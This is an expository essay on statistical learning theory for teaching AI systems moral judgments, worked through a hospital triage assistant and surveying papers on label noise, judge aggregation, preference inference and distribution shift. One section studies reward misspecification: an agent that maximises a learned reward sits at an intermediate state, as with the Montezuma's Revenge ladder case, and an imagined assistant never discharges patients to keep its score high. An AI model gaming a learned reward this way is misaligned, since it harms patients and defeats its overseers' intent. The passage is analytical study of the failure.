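Learning takes more cases when the demonstrator is imperfect. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) gives the example of two possible answers, only one of them acceptable, and a demonstrator who chooses the acceptable one slightly more than half the time. To match the demonstrator, the learner has to detect that small bias, which takes on the order of 1/ε² cases. If the learner may return two answers and only the better one counts,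 it can return both. Chakraborty and Ma prove that in general two answers are enough to bring the number of cases back to order 1/ε. This could help an assistant that advises a doctor, but two answers narrow the choice very little when there are only three possible actions, and an assistant that acts on its own has to choose one.

### The alignment dimension

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, allow R to be infinite but give the learner more help. In every context, a reference policy, such as an existing language model, proposes k actions. During training, someone marks each proposal as acceptable or not. After training, the learner must pick an acceptable action from k new proposals.

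The paper measures the complexity of a class by its alignment dimension, which is the size of the largest set of triples that the class shatters. Each triple consists of a context and two actions. A class shatters a set of triples if, for every way of picking one action from each triple, some reward function in the class accepts all the picked actions and rejects all the others. The main theorem is that a class is learnable in this setting if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

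The table shows two classes of four reward functions each, for two patients and the actions "treat now" and "wait". The entries are the actions each function accepts.

| Function | First class, patient A | First class, patient B | Second class, patient A | Second class, patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | treat | treat | treat | treat |
| 2 | treat | wait | treat | either |
| 3 | wait | treat | either | treat |
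| 4 | wait | wait | either | either |

The first class contains a function for every way of picking one action per patient, so it shatters both triples and has alignment dimension 2. The learner can't infer anything about B from what it learns about A. In the second class, no function accepts waiting and rejects treatment, so the class shatters no triple and has alignment dimension 0. The learner needs no training cases. It chooses treatment whenever the reference policy proposes it and otherwise waits, which is acceptable provided that at least one of the proposals is.

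Hanneke and colleagues extend the second pattern to infinitely many contexts. The reward class then has infinite VC dimension, so no finite sample would be enough to learn in which contexts waiting is acceptable. The alignment dimension is still 0, so an agent can act permissibly without knowing everything that is permissible. But it can go wrong if it picks an arbitrary reward function that fits the sample and then takes any action that function labels acceptable, because the function may wrongly label waiting as acceptable for every patient outside the sample.

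This result is a reason to prefer designs with a safe default action, but good defaults are hard to find in ethics. Every function in the class has to accept the default, and treating a patient immediately is not a safe default when the patient may refuse. In another of the paper's examples, one action is acceptable in every context except a single unidentified one, where the other action is acceptable instead. That exception raises the alignment dimension to 1. It also means that the cautious policy of choosing only actions that every remaining function accepts no longer works, because a new context may have no such action.

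For any class with finite alignment dimension, the paper's learner uses the training cases to learn how to compare two actions. It then runs a tournament, comparing every pair of proposals and returning the one with the most wins. Suppose B of the proposals are unacceptable, and the learner always prefers an acceptable proposal to an unacceptable one. Each acceptable proposal then wins at least B comparisons, and each unacceptable one wins at most B − 1, so the winner is acceptable.

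All this depends on the reference policy, which Hanneke and colleagues assume proposes an acceptable action with probability at least γ in almost every context. Their learner needs at least (1/γ) ln(2/ε) proposals per context. For the triage assistant, the assumption is easy to meet, since picking one of the three actions at random gives γ = 1/3 as long as one of them is acceptable, and 16 proposals are enough for ε = 0.01. If γ is 0.01, the learner needs 530 proposals for the same ε, and the number of training cases in their bound grows roughly with the square of the number of proposals.

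For an agent that composes its own plans, γ is a substantial moral assumption because it must hold in each kind of context, not just on average. If a policy proposes good actions for 99% of patients but never proposes respecting a refusal, it fails the assumption for every positive γ, and no selection method can choose an action that was never proposed. The theorem covers only yes-or-no acceptability and requires the true reward function to be in the class. It shows what makes a class of moral standards learnable, but not whether the correct standard belongs to such a class.

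### Enough data but too much computation

Even when a small sample is enough, the learner has to find a good function. Stenseke collects results on how hard this search can be. Several show that a problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

| What the learner has to find | Difficulty |
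|---|---|
| A weighted sum that fits every label, when one exists | fast, by linear programming |
| The best weighted sum, when none fits every label | NP-hard |
| A rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", stated in that form | NP-hard |
| Any function that predicts as well as an unknown logical formula of moderate length | as hard as breaking widely used codes |

Aaronson concludes from results like the last one that, if the basic assumptions of cryptography are true, some functions are impossible to learn in practice even though the learner has enough data to identify them.

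In some cases the difficulty comes from the form the answer must take. A hospital might want a rule with two clauses, each listing any number of conditions, because its staff could read and check it. But "(A and B) or (C and D)" is equivalent to "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". A learner that may use the longer form can start with every condition that has one part or two parts joined by "or", and delete each one that some patient labelled "treat now" fails to meet. Thirty features give 1,800 such conditions, so this is fast. However, the longer form allows many more rules, which raises the finite-class bound at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 from about 6,900 labelled cases to about 125,000. The resulting rule is also harder to read.

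These are also worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier. If triage depends on three of thirty features, a computer can check all 4,060 sets of three against 2,010 cases in seconds. The result for imperfect weighted sums is more troubling because human labels rarely fit any simple function exactly. Practitioners then settle for a good function instead of the best one. If the search goes badly, the designer can see that the training error stays high, but a poorly chosen class also keeps it high.

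### How people learn moral judgments

Mathematics cannot determine which class contains the correct moral function. Some evidence comes from people, who acquire moral judgments from what look like very few cases. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes an explanation and compares the problem to learning a language, where children also hear a limited number of examples and go on to judge sentences they have never heard.

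In their model, a moral theory is a set of weights on six principles: concern for oneself, kin, one's own group, all people, those with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. A person values another's welfare at the sum of the weights that apply to their relationship. Suppose Anna's weights are 0.3 for kin, 0.2 for her group and 0.1 for all people. She values the welfare of a cousin from her own group at 0.6 and that of a stranger from another group at 0.1. If she can give the cousin a benefit of 10 or the stranger a benefit of 50, she will tend to help the cousin, because 0.6 × 10 = 6 is more than 0.1 × 50 = 5.

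This structure gives a learner much less to find out. In a society of twenty people there are 380 values one person can place on another, but each person has only six weights. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so observing one of them gives information about the rest. If people always chose the option they valued more and the learner knew their relationships, each choice between two options would depend on the sign of a weighted sum with six weights. The class would then have a VC dimension of at most 6.

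Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a learner that observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions in such a society, mostly by its own kin and group. It quickly inferred the weights of those people but remained very uncertain about the other group.

The simulations show that moral trade-offs would be easy to learn if they had this form, but they are weaker evidence that moral trade-offs do have it, because the six principles were built into the model and no children took part. In addition, the target in the simulations was what people in that society valued, including any favouritism towards their own group.

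Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite work by Nichols and colleagues (2016) as one of the successes of Bayesian models in explaining how people learn abstract knowledge from sparse data. Such a model can learn from very few examples. Suppose a child considers two rules equally likely, one against killing and one against both killing and letting die. The child then hears of three violations, all killings. If the broader rule produced both kinds of violation equally often, the chance of hearing only about killings would be 1/8, compared with 1 under the narrower rule. After three cases, the probability of the narrower rule is therefore 1/(1 + 1/8), or about 89%.

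Three cases are enough because the child began with only two rules. So human learning is good evidence only that moral judgments are simple for a learner with human expectations. The model's six principles are at best a rough sketch of those expectations.

### Large networks and short descriptions

Large neural networks are further evidence, because they often generalise from far less data than the finite-class bound requires. The VC dimension does not help explain this, because a network that can fit every possible labelling of its training cases has a VC dimension at least as large as the sample, which makes the VC bound useless.

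Other bounds depend on how briefly someone can describe the function that training produced. Before seeing any labels, the designer fixes a code that assigns each function a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. In the finite-class argument every function got an equal share of δ. Here, a function with a description of L bits gets the share 2^(−L), and the code guarantees that the shares add up to at most 1. The rest of the argument is unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m cases satisfies

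error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. If the designer starts from a network already trained on other text, the description only has to cover what moral training changed. Suppose those changes fit into 1,000 numbers of sixteen bits each, so that L is 16,000. For ε = δ = 0.01, the bound then requires about 1.1 million cases, compared with 1.1 trillion if the description covers every parameter of a billion-parameter network. The labelled cases must not have been in the text the network was first trained on, because the designer has to fix the code before seeing them.

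Such a bound could also be evidence about morality itself. If a short description were enough to turn a general language model into one that fits moral labels, those labels would be simple relative to what the model had already learned. Delphi's result with fewer than 2,000 examples points in this direction, but it comes from a test, not a bound of this kind, and about one judgment in eight was still wrong. Everyday verdicts may take few bits to describe and others many more. The lower accuracy that Morlat and colleagues reached on ambiguous scenarios would fit this explanation, but it may only reflect disagreement among their participants.

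## Are the labels correct?

When people disagree about a moral case, at most one of their conflicting labels can match the target function. A PAC guarantee bounds how often a learned function disagrees with its labels, which may differ from how often it is wrong. Suppose the triage assistant disagrees with its doctors' labels for 1% of patients, and those labels are wrong for 3%. The assistant can be wrong only when it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so its true error is at most 4%. Its true error is also at least 2%, because it must agree with the wrong label for at least 2% of patients.

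The outlook is better if the wrong labels are random slips. Suppose there are only two actions, and each label independently has a 3% chance of being the wrong one. A function that differs from the correct one for a share d of patients then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

0.03(1 − d) + 0.97d = 0.03 + 0.94d.

The correct function has d = 0 and therefore the lowest rate. If it is in the hypothesis class, and the learner's rate is within 1 percentage point of the best in the class, the learner's true error is at most 0.01/0.94, or about 1.1%. The assistant would then be more accurate than the doctors who labelled its training cases. This result depends on slips being equally likely for every patient, so it does not apply if doctors habitually make uninsured patients wait.

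### Judges who follow different rules

Labels often come from several people who follow different rules. *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2019) extends PAC learning to this situation.

1. One function in a known class H is correct. It gives each case a yes-or-no label.
2. Each judge has a function of their own, drawn independently from a distribution of noisy versions of the correct one.
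3. Each judge receives random cases and labels them consistently by that function.
4. The learner sees the labels, knows who gave each one, and tries to recover the correct function.

Their example has three judges, who each label three cases. The table below replaces their abstract features with triage features.

| In danger | Treatment likely to help | Consents | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Majority |
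|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | treat | wait | wait | wait |
| yes | no | yes | treat | treat | – | treat |
| yes | yes | no | treat | – | treat | treat |
| no | no | yes | – | wait | wait | wait |

H contains only conjunctions, which are rules of the form "treat if all of these conditions hold". Alice's labels fit the rule "in danger", Bob's fit "in danger and consents", and Charlie's fit either "treatment likely to help" or "in danger and treatment likely to help".

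One way to combine the judges' labels is to choose the conjunction that conflicts with the fewest of the nine. This gives "treat everyone in danger", which has two conflicts. Another way is to take the majority label for each patient and choose the conjunction that conflicts with the fewest of those four labels. Four conjunctions then tie with one conflict each: "in danger", "treatment likely to help", "in danger and treatment likely to help", and "in danger and consents". The hospital could end up with a rule that requires consent or one that ignores it, depending on how it combines the same labels and breaks the tie. The first method's rule also treats the patient in the first row, whom two of the three judges would make wait.

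Zhang and Conitzer prove conditions under which a method recovers the correct function exactly. They measure the distance between two functions by the probability that they give different labels to a random case. Their first theorem covers the method that minimises conflicts with individual labels. It has two conditions:

- On average, a judge's function is closer to the correct function than to any other function in H, by a margin of at least α.
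- The distance from a judge's function to any fixed function stays near its average. A parameter β, which never needs to exceed 1/2, measures the spread.

The method then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, given on the order of ln(|H|/δ)β²/α² judges and ln(|H|/δ)/α² labels in total. Suppose H has 1,000 functions, α and δ are both 0.05, and no judge's function differs from the correct one in more than 10% of cases, which allows β = 0.1. With the constants in the proof, the method then needs about 81,300 labels, or 25 from each of 3,252 judges. If the hospital knows nothing about how much the judges' functions differ from the correct one, it has to use β = 1/2 and needs about 81,300 judges with one label each.

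The second theorem covers a different method, which fits a function to each judge separately and then takes the functions' majority vote on each case. The theorem requires finitely many possible cases, a minimum distance between any two functions in H, and judges who are each right with probability at least 1/2 + θ on every case. The number of judges needed is then of order ln(N/δ)/θ², where N is the number of cases. Alice, Bob and Charlie are too few judges for this method, which gives "treat patients in danger who consent or whom treatment is likely to help". That rule matches all four majority labels but is not a conjunction, so it can't be the correct function if H contains the correct function.

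These general bounds can be far too high when we know more about how judges err. Zhang and Conitzer also study a model in which each of n features counts for or against a "yes", with equal weight. Each judge has the correct direction for a feature with probability 1 − η and a random direction otherwise. A simple algorithm checks, for each feature, whether "yes" labels tend to accompany it. The number of labels it needs grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with n² under the first theorem and at least n^(7/2) under the second. But in this model, every judge is still more likely to be right than wrong about every feature.

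### Independent and shared error

The second theorem relies mainly on the condition that judges are usually right on every case. Suppose the judges' functions are already known, each judge is right with probability 0.6 on each of 1,000 cases, and the hospital wants 95% confidence that the majority is right on all of them.

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that no more than half of m judges are right on a given case is at most e^(−2m × 0.1²), or e^(−0.02m).
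2. The chance that this happens on any of the 1,000 cases is at most 1,000e^(−0.02m).
3. Setting this to at most 0.05 gives m ≥ ln(20,000)/0.02, which is 495.2, so 496 judges are enough.

A group of 841 judges can almost certainly be right about every one of a million cases, even though each judge gets 40% of them wrong.

Now suppose that each judge has only a 40% chance of being right on one case. The majority then becomes more likely to be wrong as the hospital adds judges. A majority of 25 judges is right about 15% of the time, a majority of 101 about 2%, and a majority of 496 less than 0.01%.

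Judges can agree and still be wrong if they have learned the same bad habit. Zhang and Conitzer give the extreme example of noise that turns each correct function into one particular other function. Every judge would then hold the same mistaken view, and they would agree perfectly. No analysis of their labels could reveal the mistake, because judges who correctly held that view would produce the same labels. High agreement between judges therefore doesn't rule out a shared bias, or even make one less likely, though it is evidence against random slips.

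A hospital can reduce this risk by recruiting judges with different training, but only if most of them judge correctly in the cases where the habit leads to errors. It can also check the factual part of a judgment against later events. If doctors said that treatment would not help uninsured patients, and those who were treated recovered, the hospital's records would show the error. Later events can't show in the same way whether a patient's refusal should have been decisive.

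Zhang and Conitzer leave open whether a correct moral function exists, and suggest treating it as "merely a useful fiction". Even if none exists, the proof of their first theorem shows that the learner finds the function with the least average disagreement with the population of judges, as long as no other function comes close. Calling that function correct requires a further assumption.

### Inferring values from flawed choices

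A hospital might treat biased labels as evidence of what doctors value. An exhausted doctor who cares about patients' lives will sometimes choose badly, and a learner that detected exhaustion could infer the doctor's values and discard the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to separate values from mistakes.

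They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R assigns a score to each action in each situation and represents the person's values. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill and biases. The behaviour is then p(R), and the learner sees only that. Consider a doctor who always makes uninsured patients wait:

| What the doctor values | How the doctor turns values into actions |
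|---|---|
| Treating insured patients first | always picks the best action |
| Treating uninsured patients first | always picks the worst action |
| Treating patients by need | picks the best action apart from a bias against the uninsured |
| Nothing | follows a fixed habit |

All four explanations predict the same action for every patient, so we can't tell them apart by watching the doctor for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

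Suppose an agent that doesn't know R must choose once between treating and waiting, where the right action scores 1 and the wrong one −1. A fixed choice may lose 2 points relative to the best action. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and the general theorem shows that no policy can guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum.

Preferring simple explanations, which is how learning theorists usually escape such results, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and explanations such as "follows a fixed habit" contain hardly anything else. A believable account also has to specify the doctor's biases and how strong they are, which probably makes it longer. Reversing both the values and the planner takes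 only a few extra symbols, so an explanation with the opposite values is about as simple as one with the true values. These results depend on a programming language that can express the basic steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that believable accounts are more complex, and support this with examples of how intricate and variable human biases are.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot derive from observation. They relate this to Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree about who is being irrational, so the result is no reason to give up on inferring values. A hospital could assume, for example, that doctors' verdicts at a case review reflect their values better than their decisions at four in the morning do. That seems reasonable,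 but the doctors' behaviour can't confirm it, since what they say at the review is also behaviour. Like a hypothesis class, the assumption has to be chosen before learning starts.

### Means mistaken for ends

Feedback can mislead a learner even when the person giving it makes no mistakes. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike vegetables and want to stay healthy. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthy desserts instead of cooking more vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent that maximises a learned reward over time can perform when it confuses means with ends.

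Their example has three states. The common state has reward 0, and an agent that tries to leave it has only a small probability ε of succeeding at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the means, which has reward −1. There it can stay or move on to the end, which has a large reward M. From the end, the agent returns to the common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always tries to move spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, for an agent that stays at the means forever.

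People who judge a situation also consider where it leads. In the longer term, the means is worth about 97 points more than the common state, and the end about 99 more, because an agent at the means is only one step from the large reward. Suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% this longer-term value. The means then scores about 1.94 and the end about 100. Moving through all three states earns about 1.00 per step, but staying at the means earns 1.94, so an agent that maximises the learned reward stays there and gets a true average of −1, the worst possible.

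Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. For any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the agent ends up with the worst average once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how the confusion can arise. A standard method learns rewards from people's choices between two short stretches of behaviour, on the assumption that people compare only the rewards within those stretches. If people also count what they expect to happen afterwards, and the stretches are single steps from the same starting state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the longer-term value, apart from a constant. The labels are accurate, so collecting more of them does not correct the error, which comes from the method's assumption about what people compare.

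The failure depends on the agent being unable to visit the most rewarding states often, but able to stay easily in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study in which an agent learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback and stopped at the top of a ladder it was supposed to climb on its way to a key. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps prompting patients to resist a compulsion for a minute and never cures them. They admit that their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings, so the theorem shows how the failure can arise but does not estimate how often it does.

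The triage assistant avoids this problem as long as it only copies the labelled action for each patient. The problem could arise if the hospital turned the doctors' approval into a score to maximise over a patient's whole stay. Doctors approve of moving a patient to observation because recovery usually follows, but an agent could keep raising its score by never discharging anyone.

### Majorities and minorities

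Some moral disagreement may not involve any error. If two groups weigh a patient's wishes against the patient's survival differently, perhaps neither group's labels are a noisy version of the truth. A designer who combines their labels is then settling a conflict between the groups.

The website *Moral Machine* asked visitors which of two groups of people or animals a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 voters. Its method fits a set of weights to each voter and averages them across voters. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse how this averaging affects a minority. They assume that there are two groups of voters, that everyone within a group has the same weights, and that the cases show no overall pattern.

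An arrow can represent each group's weights. If the angle between the arrows is φ degrees, the groups disagree about a share φ/180 of cases. The averaged arrow lies between them. If it is ψ degrees from the majority's arrow, the minority gets its way in a share ψ/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results:

| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
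|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when the groups disagree most. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's and hardly change the direction of the average.

These figures assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. If people can exaggerate, the majority can always choose a report that makes the average match its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group gains by changing its report. For a minority of 30%, such an outcome exists if the angle is below about 155°.

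Voting on each case separately or taking the median of each weight is no better for the minority, because the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person chosen at random gives the minority its proportional share and removes any reason to lie, but it leaves major decisions to chance. Pooling everyone's choices to train one model doesn't protect the minority either. In a small experiment on *Moral Machine* data, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found that such a model performed much like a voting rule that favours the most popular options.

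Under Zhang and Conitzer's second theorem, the minority's labels would count as noise. If 70% of the judges treat a patient's refusal as decisive and 30% don't, a larger sample only makes the majority's view more certain to prevail. That result is right if the 30% are mistaken but unfair if their view is legitimate, and the labels are the same in both cases.

### Opinion, consensus and truth

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection. They argue that a model trained on people's judgments can only mimic the population that supplied them. They compare this with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close to the true weight. An ox has a weight that anyone can check, and they call it a category error to treat morality the same way.

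Talat and colleagues' evidence that average opinion can be wrong is hard to dispute. Hostility towards Roma is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and many Americans once accepted slavery. Delphi's developers said their model describes people's moral views, but Talat and colleagues reply that its judgments of new situations in effect prescribe what people ought to do. They also criticise the labels. Some, such as the judgment that it is bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, concern health or religious rules instead of morality. Three crowdworkers checked each judgment, and the majority decided. Even if the workers' errors are independent, when each worker is right 60% of the time the majority is right only 64.8% of the time, so the vote removes little error.

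The two halves of this critique are in tension, however. Saying that the majority is wrong about the Roma implies that a moral question, like the weight of the ox, has an answer that does not depend on people's guesses, although nobody can check it on a scale. The examples of racism and slavery therefore support a narrower claim than that of a category error, namely that people often share moral errors and averaging does not remove shared errors.

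Talat and colleagues' argument about debate is stronger. Societies have corrected such errors because some people argued against the accepted view, and people have no way to contest the verdicts of a frozen model. A hospital could partly meet this objection by letting staff and patients challenge the assistant's decisions and by collecting new labels after a dispute.

Another option is to prove something about agreement instead of truth. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) places all possible statements on a line, for example from favouring unhindered AI development to favouring a ban. Each of n known voters approves of every statement within some interval. The learner samples statements at random and looks for the interval with the greatest total net approval (approvals minus disapprovals), giving more weight to parts of the line where statements are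 more common.

Suppose five doctors consider four equally common policies, ordered by how readily they allow a doctor to override a refusal. Two doctors approve of all four, two approve of only the first, and one approves of only the last two. The net approvals are 3, −1, 1 and 1. The interval containing all four policies has the highest total, 4, so it is the "consensus" even though three of the five doctors reject the second policy.

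Blair and colleagues prove that, with enough sampled statements, the learner finds an interval almost as good as the best one. With 100 voters, their formula requires about 7.9 million statements to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an expected score within two net votes of the best. In their simulations, far fewer statements were enough, and voters did not have to judge every one. With 100,000 sampled statements, a search that halved the remaining range at each step needed slightly more than 30 questions per voter.

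Blair and colleagues use only simulated data, and few moral disputes fit on a single line. The result also depends on who writes the statements, because the more often people write about a topic, the more it counts. Still, the theorem's target exists whatever the truth about ethics. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of consensus are possible, and choosing among them is partly a moral decision.

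### What a proof can claim

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can accept a proof that an assistant acts correctly only if it includes a premise that connects the labels to the moral facts, for example, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every case. A hospital could test its judges on cases where the answer is beyond serious doubt, but good results there would be weak evidence about the hard cases, where a shared bias is most likely to go unnoticed.

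According to relativism, moral truth depends on a society's standards. On a simple version, whatever most members approve of is right for them, so a large random sample of their judgments has no shared error. But this version implies that the first opponents of slavery in a slaveholding society were mistaken, and that a learner trained there could have been proved to act correctly. Relativists can avoid this by appealing to the standards that members would accept after informed debate. Today's labels are then only evidence of those standards, and the proof again needs a premise about how the labels relate to them.

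A claim about a named population doesn't require a theory of moral truth. For example, a hospital might prove with 95% confidence that its assistant matches the majority verdict of its senior doctors, as polled in a given month, for at least 99% of patients. If it polls all of them on every sampled case, the choice of judges adds no sampling error. If it has to estimate the majority view of a much larger profession, it needs many judges when opinion is almost evenly split. By the earlier calculation, identifying a 51% majority on each of 1,000 cases takes 49,518 judges.

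*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that such a reference to particular people is unavoidable. LaCroix asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", rather than whether it is aligned. The hospital's claim mentions the senior doctors but not the patients. If the assistant overrides a patient's refusal, the patient could accept every step of the proof and still ask why the majority of the doctors should decide.

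## Do the training cases represent the situations in which the agent acts?

Even if every label is correct and everyone, patients included, accepts the doctors' right to set them, the PAC guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the training cases. A hospital might train its triage assistant on records in which 99% of patients could speak and 1% were unconscious. If the assistant learns the correct action for every patient who can speak and a wrong one for every unconscious patient, its error is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If the hospital then moves the unchanged assistant to an ambulance service where half the patients are unconscious, its error rises to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

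The damage is limited if no context becomes much more common. Suppose no context is more than w times as likely in use as in training. Each context in which the assistant errs then adds at most w times as much to its error, so

error in use ≤ w × error in training.

In the example w is 50, and the bound is exactly 0.5. A designer who knows w can compensate with a stricter tolerance. To guarantee an error of at most 1% in the ambulance, the agent's error in the hospital must be at most 0.02%. For the epidemic agent's class of 10⁴⁰ functions, this raises the number of cases needed from 9,671 to about 484,000. But if the training distribution leaves out some contexts, for example because a hospital samples only consent forms, w is infinite and no tolerance above zero is strict enough.

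The online essay *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* considers active learning as a way around this problem. The learner keeps every function that fits the labels so far, looks for a context on which those functions disagree, and asks for its label. When triage depends on at most three of thirty features, there are at most 26.6 million candidate functions, and 25 questions would identify the correct one if each eliminated at least half of those remaining. The learner would then make no errors in any setting. According to the essay, this approach fails if the candidates are one general rule and many variants with a single exception each, because a question about one context can then eliminate only one variant. With thirty features, the exception could be in any of more than a billion contexts.

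### What unlabelled cases can show

A hospital often has records from a new setting before anyone has judged what the right actions there would be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much such records reveal. They call the training setting the source and the new setting the target, and they consider yes-or-no functions, such as "treat now" or "wait". For a class with VC dimension V and m unlabelled cases from each setting, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

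target error ≤ source error + d/2 + 4√((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ.

| Term | Meaning | What a hospital needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | how often the function errs in the training setting | labelled cases from the source |
| d/2 | take two functions in the class and compare how often they disagree in each sample; d/2 is the largest such difference | unlabelled cases from both settings |
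| The square-root term | allowance for using samples to measure d | only the sample sizes |
| λ | the smallest sum of source and target error that any one function in the class achieves | labelled cases from both settings |

The proof compares the learned function h with the function h* that achieves λ.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target.
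2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d/2 higher than the rate at which they disagree in the source.
3. Their disagreement in the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.
4. The two errors of h* add up to λ, so the target error of h is at most its source error plus d/2 plus λ. The square-root term covers the use of samples to measure d.

In the ambulance example, the learned function is wrong for 1% of hospital patients and 50% of ambulance patients. If the settings differ only in how many patients are unconscious, d/2 is 0.49. If the class contains the correct function, which makes no errors in either setting, λ is 0. Apart from the sampling allowance, the bound is 0.01 + 0.49 + 0 = 0.50, which equals the learned function's true error on ambulance patients.

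The sampling allowance can be large. For the class of straight-line rules, with V = 3 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.32 with 10,000 patients from each setting, and it falls to 0.05 only with about 560,000. But the patients' records need no labels, so a network of hospitals might have enough of them. To estimate d, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell which setting a case came from. The more accurate it is, the further apart the settings are. The best such classifier is usually too hard to compute, so in practice they approximate it.

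λ is the main difficulty for moral cases. Suppose an earthquake creates a shortage of beds, and the patients have the same mix of recorded features as before, but the shortage changes the correct action for 20% of them. Then d is 0, and comparing unlabelled records would show no difference. But any function must be wrong about each such patient either before or after the earthquake, so λ is at least 0.2. An assistant that made no mistakes before the earthquake would be wrong about 20% of patients after it.

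Ben-David and colleagues mostly have language tasks in mind, and expect λ to be small because a word that is a noun in one kind of text is usually a noun in another. Whether a moral verdict from an ordinary night also holds in a disaster is a moral question, and somebody has to judge cases from the disaster to answer it. A few of these judged cases help even if the rest come from the old setting. If the learner minimises a weighted average of its errors in the two settings, with weight α on the target, that average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(d/2 + λ). With α = 0.9, the 0.49 in the ambulance example falls to 0.049, although a small target sample makes the estimate of the average less certain.

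### When actions change the next contexts

A triage assistant that makes one choice per patient has little influence on who arrives next. Now suppose it reassesses a patient on a ward every hour for 100 hours, having learned by imitating a doctor. What it does in one hour affects the patient's condition in the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that mistakes can compound in this situation, so that the total loss grows with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument:

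1. Let ε be the chance that the assistant departs from the doctor's action in a context that the doctor's own decisions have led to, and let H be the number of steps.
2. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is at most ε.
3. After that mistake, the patient may be in a condition that no patient of the doctor's ever reached. The training error gives no information about such conditions, so in the worst case the assistant is wrong at every step from t onwards, which is H − t + 1 steps.
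4. Adding up ε(H − t + 1) for every t from 1 to H gives an expected loss of at most εH(H + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this comes to about 5 wrong steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 0.1. A stay of 200 hours raises the worst case to about 20.

One remedy is to have the expert label the contexts that the learner reaches by its own actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", that does this. The learner acts, the expert supplies the correct action for each context the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. Such methods can keep the expected number of mistakes roughly proportional to H. The experiments used a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where the learner's mistakes harm no one.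 On a ward, those mistakes could harm patients unless the learner trained in a good simulation.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also proves that, in the worst case, a learner that can question the expert does no better than one that only imitates. This is compatible with DAgger's success in settings where the learner can recover from its mistakes. For example, knowing what a doctor would do after a mistake helps only if the patient can still recover.

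Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), later found that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions. The finite-class bound gives a simple example if each complete stay counts as one training case. Suppose the doctor always follows one of the 25,791 triage functions that use at most three of four features, and the learner finds a function that matches the doctor in every hour of 1,316 stays. With 95% confidence, that function departs from the doctor's actions at least once in at most 1% of new stays. In all the others, the assistant does what the doctor would do, so it never reaches an unfamiliar condition. The expected number of wrong steps in a stay of H hours is therefore at most 0.01H, which is 1 for 100 hours and 2 for 200.

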